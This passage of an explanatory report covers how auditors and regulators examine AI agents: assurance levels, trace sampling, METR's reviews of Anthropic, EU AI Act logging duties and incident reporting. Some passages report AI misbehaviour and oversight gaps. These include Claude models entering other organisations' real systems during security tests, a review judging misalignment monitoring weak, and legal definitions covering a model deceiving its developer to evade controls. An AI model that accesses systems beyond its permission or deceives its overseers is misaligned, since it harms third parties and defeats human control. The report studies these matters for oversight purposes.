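| Gray-box | Which step introduced the address, and whether the recorded approval covers the text sent | Whether the traces are complete and the company selected them fairly |
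| White-box | What the policy check can catch, and whether a change removes the fault in reruns | What happened in runs that nobody recorded |
| People and documents | Who designed the approval step, and whether the company knew of earlier complaints | Whether daily practice matches the account |

An auditor who examines only one part of a system can reach a false conclusion about the whole, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls an abstraction error. For example, the email agent might pass every technical test in a company where staff share passwords, and an auditor who saw only the test results could wrongly conclude that the deployment is secure.

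### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish them. The levels range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that can withstand deception by the company. Auditors should get more access at higher levels, which may include model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews.

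In the table below, the last two columns apply the levels to the email agent for illustration.

| Level | Access and method | Example conclusion | Error left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | "In our tests and in the traces supplied, a human approved each email" | The company supplied unrepresentative traces |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | "Mail records and login data support the company's account of approvals" | Records outside the agreed scope contradict it |
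| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, covering all relevant systems and organisational processes | "Approval works as described wherever the company uses the agent" | Staff coordinated to deceive the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Enough verification to rule out deception that would change the result | "Approval works as described, even if the company tried to mislead us" | Mistakes in the standard or in the auditor's judgement |

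The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the most capable. It described this level as the peak of practice in January 2026. It sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the paper calls for research and pilot audits to make them feasible.

The levels were designed for companies that train frontier models. A business that uses an email agent has no training process to inspect, and its auditor is unlikely to get access to the model supplier's. The auditor will probably have to rely on someone else's audit of the model, done for the supplier, and disclose this.

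Other parts of the scheme carry over well. Two of the paper's four risk categories, unintended behaviour and information security, cover the disclosed address. A small company can also state how much of an audit's evidence came from its own staff, and which changes would make its conclusion outdated. An AAL-1 audit might be enough if the email agent schedules meetings, but not if it writes to customers about their medical records.

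### What a sample of runs can show

An auditor with access to traces can rarely read them all. Suppose a share p of runs break a rule and the auditor draws n runs at random. Each run has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of runs break the rule, a sample of 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of containing at least one violation, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

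Drawing a violation isn't the same as recognising it. The auditor may overlook an address in an attachment, or accept an approval that covered an earlier draft. If the auditor recognises a share r of the violations in the sample, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ. Recognising only half of them has the same effect as halving the rate:

| Random runs | Chance of finding a violation if the auditor recognises all | Chance if the auditor recognises half |
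|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

If the log has no approval field, the auditor can't recognise an unapproved email, so r is zero and the auditor has no chance of finding a violation, however large the sample.

Even if the auditor recognises every violation, a clean sample provides only limited assurance. If 3,000 random runs contain no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all runs break the rule. For an agent that makes a million runs a year, that still allows up to about 1,000 violations. Sampling is even less likely to catch rare disasters. If one run in 100,000 leaks a whole customer database, a sample of 3,000 runs has only a 3% chance of including a leak, and the auditor would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance.

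For rare and serious breaches, a targeted search is usually a better use of the auditor's time. For example, the auditor could read every run in which the agent exported more than 100 records. This search may find more breaches, but it can't show how common they are among all runs.

### When the company chooses the sample

The formula assumes that every run is equally likely to be sampled. If the company picks 3,000 traces and leaves out those with violations, the auditor's chance of finding a violation is zero, although the formula still gives 95%.

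A sample can mislead even if the company is honest. It may have kept traces only from customers who agreed to storage, and those customers may use the agent differently. Or it may hand over all the runs from only three days of the year. If every violation happened on one day, after a faulty update, three randomly chosen days would have less than a 1% chance of including it.

An auditor can reduce this risk by asking the company for a full list of run identifiers before drawing the sample, and keeping a fingerprint of the list. The auditor then picks the runs with a random-number generator and asks for exactly those. If the company can produce all but ten of the 3,000 traces, the auditor should say so in the report. At a violation rate of 0.1%, the auditor would expect only about three violations in the sample, and the ten missing traces could easily include all of them.

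The list itself may have gaps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found another set from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth case, from January.

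Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known cases again, but no others as serious. The larger search makes another missed case less likely, but Claude would not have reviewed any violation that the first scan failed to flag. An outside auditor who sampled at random from the original 141,000 could not have found the fourth case, because it was not among them.

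### METR's review of a safety argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 are among the best-documented examples of what outsiders can learn inside an AI company. They covered risks from the company's most capable models, which are much harder to assess than whether someone approved an email.

In August 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. The section on misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated, partly by monitoring how staff use the models inside the company.

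Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence described, but not whether Anthropic had described its evidence correctly.

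Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

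Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. Public readers can follow the review's reasoning, but without the withheld examples they can't judge how weak the monitoring was.

### METR's assessment of research acceleration

METR had far more than a document to work from in its next assessment, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic for the eleven weeks up to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw test scores for unreleased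 models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage from METR quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

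In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The agreement allowed METR to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

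Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but can't fill them. They can examine the published benchmark estimate, which includes results for unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that without those results, a reader could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump. Readers can't examine the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, because Anthropic redacted it. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

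A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), showed the gap between public and private accounts most clearly. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

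The public sentence was defensible as a best estimate, but it left out most of the uncertainty. Nobody with access only to the public version could have noticed the omission.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from auditors and the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. It presents access for evaluators as a substitute for publication, since outsiders can examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

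Giving an auditor access creates another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes no sensitive information was lost, but it considered both incidents near-misses. An auditor of the email agent would hold customers' addresses, so a breach at the auditor could disclose more personal data than the agent ever had.

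Deep access is expensive too. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks spent on a single broad question. A firm that pays a small monthly fee for an email agent could not justify that expense. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests ways to reduce the risks of deep access, though not the cost. Part of the audit team could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that the auditors may not see, though they would need some way to check the summary.

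### Why auditors ask for more

Auditors object that a company that controls their access can choose what they find. The two accounts of the factor of two show how much a reader's impression depends on which one they see.

Auditors also object to depending on the organisation they are judging. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final text. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to restrain Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it grants METR. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

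METR's published record partly answers this criticism. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The misalignment review was also critical, and Anthropic left it unchanged. These cases show that a reviewer without secure independence can still publish unwelcome findings, but not whether the prospect of losing access made any reviewer more cautious.

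Anthropic changed the terms in October. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks in its offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can still require some redactions. It can no longer veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who works in the company's office, on its equipment, will find it hard to be operationally independent.

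*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. It also calls for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Companies should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

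Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' current statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for any auditor to test. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that outside scientists don't have to trust their judgement. Publication also lets outsiders tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra concedes that publication will never be complete, and that METR withheld the prompts and code it used in an earlier investigation.

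A business with an email agent can avoid much of this problem by making claims that a record could disprove. It could replace "We maintain strong human oversight," which is almost impossible to disprove, with "A team leader approves the exact text of every email before the agent sends it," which a single email sent without approval would disprove.

### Is the tested agent the one in use?

An auditor may test an agent thoroughly and still know little about the version that customers use. In the security tests described above, Anthropic ran its models without the safeguards included in the released versions, as is standard for such tests. The results therefore show what a model is capable of, but not how the released product would behave. The testers also believed, and told Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems.

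To match the tested agent with the deployed one, an auditor has to compare each part separately:

| Part | What to compare | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and policy check | Fingerprints of the code in the test and on the live server | The vendor, or an auditor with access to the server |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | The exact text in test traces and in recent live traces | Anyone with both sets of traces |
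| Permissions | The data and accounts that the agent can reach | Whoever runs the database and mail server |
| Model | The dated version and its settings | The model supplier |
| Approval step | What the screen displays and who can use it | An auditor who watches staff at work |

A fingerprint is convincing only if the auditor knows where it came from. If the vendor calculates both fingerprints and emails them, both could come from the test version. The check is more reliable if the auditor calculates the second fingerprint on the live server, on a day the vendor did not choose.

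As a separate check, the auditor can open an ordinary customer account and, without telling the company, send the live agent the same requests as the test agent. A company that recognised the auditor's account could give it a more careful version of the agent.

Since outputs vary, the auditor has to compare rates. Suppose the test agent discloses no addresses in 100 requests and the live agent discloses five in 100. If the two agents were identical, all five disclosures would come from the live agent only about 3% of the time, so the auditor would have good reason to suspect a difference. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that the agents are the same, because two different agents can behave alike on 100 requests.

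A match between the audited system and the live one can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as companies change the model or the software around it, and as people use it differently. It recommends that findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For the email agent, a new model version or a rewritten policy check could trigger a new test, and software could compare the live configuration with the audited one every day.

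Even with a dated version of the rented model, neither the vendor nor the auditor can confirm which weights produced a particular email. They have to trust the supplier, unless it runs the model on secure hardware that can prove which program is running.

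## What documents and logs do regulators require?

Regulators can demand documents by law, whereas auditors usually have to negotiate for access. The European Union's main law of this kind for AI is the AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. Its detailed rules on documents and logs cover only AI systems it classes as high-risk, and do not start to apply until December 2027. Companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as the language models inside agents, have had separate documentation duties since August 2025.

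The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them, and has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain such a model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. It also describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". What a company has to document depends mainly on what its agent is for.

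### When an agent is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

Screening job applicants is on the Annex III list, but ordinary customer service is not. According to Nannini and colleagues, a customer-service agent is normally subject only to transparency rules and data protection law, though it can become high-risk if it contributes to credit or insurance decisions.

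The email agent that disclosed a home address would therefore probably not be high-risk, so the AI Act would not require its vendor to write a technical file or anyone to keep its logs. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots and other interactive systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The recipient's complaint would mostly fall under data protection law, which requires the company to be able to show that it handled personal data lawfully.

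If the same vendor also sells a recruitment agent that reads CVs, ranks candidates and emails those who are unsuccessful, that agent would be high-risk. An agent that only scheduled interviews might not be, because the Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people by automatically evaluating them using their personal data. The law firm Cuatrecasas says that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does more than preparatory work. A vendor that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before selling the agent, register the agent in an EU database and show its reasoning to authorities on request.

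A deployer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. If a company bought the email agent and used it to rank job applicants, the company would legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The vendor would then have to give the company documentation, a list of known limitations and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited customers from turning the agent into a high-risk system. However, DLA Piper (2026) interprets the draft guidelines to mean that vendors who market general-purpose AI for work such as recruitment may not be able to avoid the high-risk class through their terms of service.

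The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. They also address agentic systems, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission's guidelines are not law, but Secure Privacy expects authorities to use them as a starting point (*EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*). The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

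### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time.

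The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026. The EU published it in its Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. Accounts of the change may give earlier dates because the regulation passed through several stages. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) reported a provisional deal on 7 May, the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council approved the regulation on 29 June.

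The postponement covers the rules on which systems are high-risk, what those systems must be able to do, and what their providers and deployers must do. It does not cover the rules on monitoring after sale or on the powers of authorities. But those rules depend on a system being classed as high-risk, so they will probably have little effect on a recruitment agent before December 2027.

Some agents may be exempt for longer. If the recruitment agent is already on the market on 2 December 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The vendor may sell the unchanged version to new customers without having to comply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

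Agent vendors may not keep this exemption for long, because they often replace the model, instructions or tools. But a vendor could be tempted to put off an improvement to avoid the paperwork.

### The technical file

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full text of the Act with the changes marked. The 2026 amendment left most of the duties to keep records as they were:

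| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Companies somewhat larger than small businesses may also use a simplified form |
| Instructions for deployers (Article 13) | Provider, as part of the technical documentation | Ten years | None |
| Plan for monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider, as part of the technical documentation | Ten years | A voluntary template replaces a planned binding one |
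| Quality management documents (Article 17) | Provider | Ten years | More small companies may follow simplified rules |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it | None |

The provider has to write the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents. For the recruitment agent, these would include:

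- its purpose, its version and the other systems it works with, such as the applicant database and the mail server
- the models and tools that the vendor took from other companies, and how it changed them
- the main design choices and the reasons for them, including what the ranking tries to optimise
- the test data, the measures of accuracy and possible discriminatory effects, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
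- the ways it could foreseeably go wrong, and its accuracy for particular groups of people
- the arrangements for human oversight and cybersecurity
- changes that the vendor planned in advance, and changes it has made since

The file also has to describe the vendor's risk management system and list the standards the vendor followed. It would not show why the agent rejected a particular applicant.

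### Instructions to deployers

The instructions for use are the part of the file written for customers. They must state the agent's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs. Where relevant, they also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

Employers that use the agent must follow these instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the instructions require a recruiter to review every rejection, an employer that lets the agent send rejections unreviewed breaches its own legal duty. Vague instructions would make such a breach harder to prove. Public bodies, private companies providing public services, and some lenders and insurers must also assess how certain high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights before first using them.

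### What the logs must show

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use.

The Act sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as systems that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for recruitment agents. Article 12 does not mention tool calls, approvals or the text that a reviewer saw, and it does not require logs to be protected against later tampering by the company.

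Vendors could therefore comply with Article 12 in very different ways. One might record the time, input and output of every tool call, while another might record only each candidate's score and any errors. Nobody has yet tested in an investigation how little logging is enough. A compliant log may still lack the field needed to resolve a particular dispute.

Six months is also a short time in a hiring dispute. If the agent rejected an applicant in January and the applicant complained in August, the employer might already have deleted the log. An authority could argue that a recruitment agent's purpose calls for a longer period, but the Act does not specify one. Data protection law can also weigh against keeping logs longer, because it limits how long companies may keep personal data. The technical file must be kept for ten years, but it contains little about individual applicants.

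### Logs held by other companies

Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their control, so most of this duty falls on whichever company hosts the recruitment agent, whether that is the vendor or the employer. A company that only rents out the underlying model is neither the agent's provider nor its deployer, so the six-month rule does not apply to its copies of the prompts.

The Act addresses this gap through Article 25, which requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The amended article lists AI models among the things supplied, and authorities can now fine companies that breach it. A careful vendor could use the agreement to secure notice of every change to the model and the right to obtain stored prompts during an investigation. The duty exempts suppliers of free and open-source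 tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance to check whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The vendor of the recruitment agent might ask employers how often recruiters overturned the agent's rankings, and whether that rate differed between groups of applicants. Reporting serious incidents to the authorities is a separate duty.

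The Commission was supposed to set a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. If the guidance arrives at its deadline, vendors will have only three months before the rules for recruitment agents start. Vendors gain flexibility, but authorities may find it harder to compare plans in different formats.

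### What authorities can demand

If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must hand over the documents that show compliance and the logs it controls. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can also get full access to the technical documentation and the training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their work. The provider may have to give them remote access, for instance through a software interface.

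Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must need it to assess whether the system complies, and must either have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's documents and data or have found them insufficient. In the recruitment case, an authority would probably start with the file and the test results. It could ask for the code if it still could not tell, for example, whether the harness filtered out applicants above a certain age.

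If a national authority cannot finish an investigation because the vendor lacks information about a rented model, the authority can turn to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that can enforce access to that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

If one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office usually supervises the agent. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and many systems provided by financial institutions. For this role, the amendment lets the AI Office inspect premises, question staff, copy records and appoint independent experts and auditors. It can also order a company to preserve data, which could stop the company from deleting logs after the six months.

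### The missing standards on logging

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details that Article 12 leaves open. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the Official Journal.

Nannini and colleagues identify two standards on logging: the European draft prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, a supporting international standard on logging by AI systems. In early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was still a working draft and had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. Of the seven main standards, only the draft on quality management had completed that stage.

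The European standards bodies aimed to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026, and arranged to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage. The amending regulation of July still cited late standards as a reason for postponing the rules. The logging draft was confidential, so Nannini and colleagues could describe its scope but not its clauses. Vendors could not tell from their account whether the draft would require a log entry for every tool call.

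They also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards, then unfinished, "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". A company does not have to follow a harmonised standard, but if it doesn't, its technical file must describe in detail how it met the requirements. An authority would then have to judge whether the company's own logging method was good enough.

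The Commission has said little about logging by agents. Its draft guidelines on high-risk systems help a vendor decide whether the logging duty applies, but they don't explain what to log. The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 12, and these could be more useful to someone designing a log.

### Can an agent that changes over time comply?

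An agent's behaviour can change after its release even if nobody rewrites its code. The agent may store notes from earlier runs, a supplier may update the model, or an outside tool may return different information. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift and conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced does not currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

The difficulty is deciding when drift counts as a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change generally requires a new assessment. Some adaptation, however, is part of how the provider designed the system to work.

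Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates recruiters chose, and after eight months it has begun to rank people with career breaks lower. The test results in the technical file describe the agent as it was at release. If the vendor has saved each version of the notes, it can find out when the ranking changed and whether the notes caused it. Without those versions, the vendor can't show that the agent still performs as documented, or that it had planned for the change.

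The EU AI Act partly accounts for systems that change after deployment. It allows systems to keep learning, but requires their providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later ones. Providers can describe planned changes in advance in the technical file. Article 12 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, which is less than an explanation of every output. An agent that words two rejection emails differently has not necessarily drifted.

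These points narrow the conclusion but do not refute it, because Nannini and colleagues limit it to drift that cannot be traced. Dated model versions and regular tests help builders spot changes in a rented model. A vendor could also record every change to the agent's memory and tools, and decide in advance how far test results may move before it withdraws the agent. Together, these measures would let the vendor trace much of the drift, although the tests could miss changes in situations they do not cover.

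Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers first list all the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. For the recruitment agent, this list would show each place where a change could enter. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so no authority has had to rule on the drift argument under them.

### What other regimes make companies produce

Outside the EU, some of the best-known AI laws concern companies that train models, while the duty to keep records of particular transactions often comes from older financial rules. The table compares what each regime asks a company to produce:

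| Regime | Who it covers | What they produce | Does it cover records of an agent's runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and summaries of risk assessments for the state | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A published safety framework | No |
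| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026 and updated in May | Organisations that build or use agents | Nothing compulsory; it recommends risk assessment, clear human responsibility, testing and monitoring | Recommended |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 | Brokers and dealers | Copies of business communications and other records | Yes, for messages and other records within the rule |
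| Canada's Guideline E-23, from May 2027 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | An inventory of models, with documentation and monitoring for each according to its risk | Not specifically |
| A 2023 model bulletin for US insurance regulators | Insurers in states that have adopted it | A written programme for AI, and evidence of testing and of checks on vendors when an examiner asks | Not specifically |

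SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers have to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of the assessment results when they release a new model. The RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Neither law would require the vendor of the recruitment agent to document anything, unless the vendor also trained a frontier model. An authority could learn from these publications how a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, but not whether an employer's agent ranks applicants fairly.

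Singapore's framework fits agents much better because it was written for them. Organisations that follow it limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, and make named people responsible at important points. The framework is voluntary, but other Singaporean laws still apply to what a company's agent does.

The American rule for brokers is much older than AI agents, but it is stricter than the AI Act about how records are stored. If a broker's agent emails a client about an investment, the firm generally has to keep a copy for three years, as it would for an employee's email. The firm must store electronic records so that nobody can alter or erase them, or keep an audit trail that lets it recreate the originals. The AI Act has no comparable rule for an agent's logs. The brokers' rule is narrower in other ways. For example, it probably doesn't cover a draft that a policy check blocked,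 because the draft was never sent to a client.

Rules on model risk concern whether a bank or insurer understands and controls the models it relies on. In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance that asked for a review by people who had not built the model, and for documentation clear enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and where it might fail. The guidance was meant for quantitative models, such as those that estimate loan losses, so it fits an agent that negotiates by email rather poorly. Canada's guideline explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Both documents help a supervisor see which models a bank uses and who has checked them, but a complete inventory would not show what an agent told a particular customer.

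The EU requires banks and other financial institutions that already have to keep internal governance records under EU financial law to keep the logs of their high-risk AI systems with those records. A financial supervisor could then examine an agent's log alongside the loan or payment it concerns.

### What an authority can do with the file

Officials can most easily check whether the file is complete. They can compare the recruitment agent's file with Annex IV and see, for instance, that the test reports are unsigned or the monitoring plan is missing. This takes little technical knowledge, and a missing document may itself be a breach. But a complete file can still be wrong, and the authority may be the first outsider to read it, because providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance before sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment.

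An authority can then compare the file with the logs. Suppose that, according to the file, a recruiter reviews every rejection, but the authority checks the logs of 2,000 rejections and finds that 1,700 emails went out within two seconds of the ranking. Either the vendor has described the system wrongly or the employer has ignored the instructions. This check only works if the logs record the times of both the ranking and the email, which Article 12 does not expressly require for a recruitment agent. The companies under investigation also supply the logs, although they can be fined separately for giving an authority false information.

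To answer questions that the records cannot settle, the authority could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age and see whether the agent ranks them differently. EU law on product safety checks lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, so the vendor need not know which account belongs to the authority. These tests would show how the current version behaves. To link the results to a rejection from last year, the authority would also need to know which version was in use at the time.

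An authority has to rely on others for the rest. It may need information about the model from the AI Office, help from outside experts to interpret the tests, and complaints from applicants to know where to look. Other public bodies can use the file too. A national equality body can request it through the market surveillance authority if it needs the file for its work. It can then compare the vendor's discrimination tests with the complaints it has received.

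## What do regulators and the public learn when an agent causes an incident?

Several laws require the companies behind AI agents to report serious incidents to authorities, in addition to keeping documents and logs. These laws cover only certain harms, and the reporting deadlines generally start when the company becomes aware of the incident, which may be long after it happened.

### Three reporting duties

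The table compares the incident rules in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 with those in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA covers IT failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms, whether or not AI is involved.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Developer of a frontier model | The financial firm |
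| What | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after a loss of control or tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls | Major IT incidents, judged by factors such as clients affected, duration, lost data and cost |
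| To whom | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | California's Office of Emergency Services | The firm's financial supervisor |
| How fast | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | First notice within 24 hours, an update within a further 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the update |
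| What the public sees | No routine publication | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | Anonymised annual statistics; affected clients hear from the firm |
| In force | Since August 2026, but with few systems to apply to | Since January 2026 | Since January 2025 |

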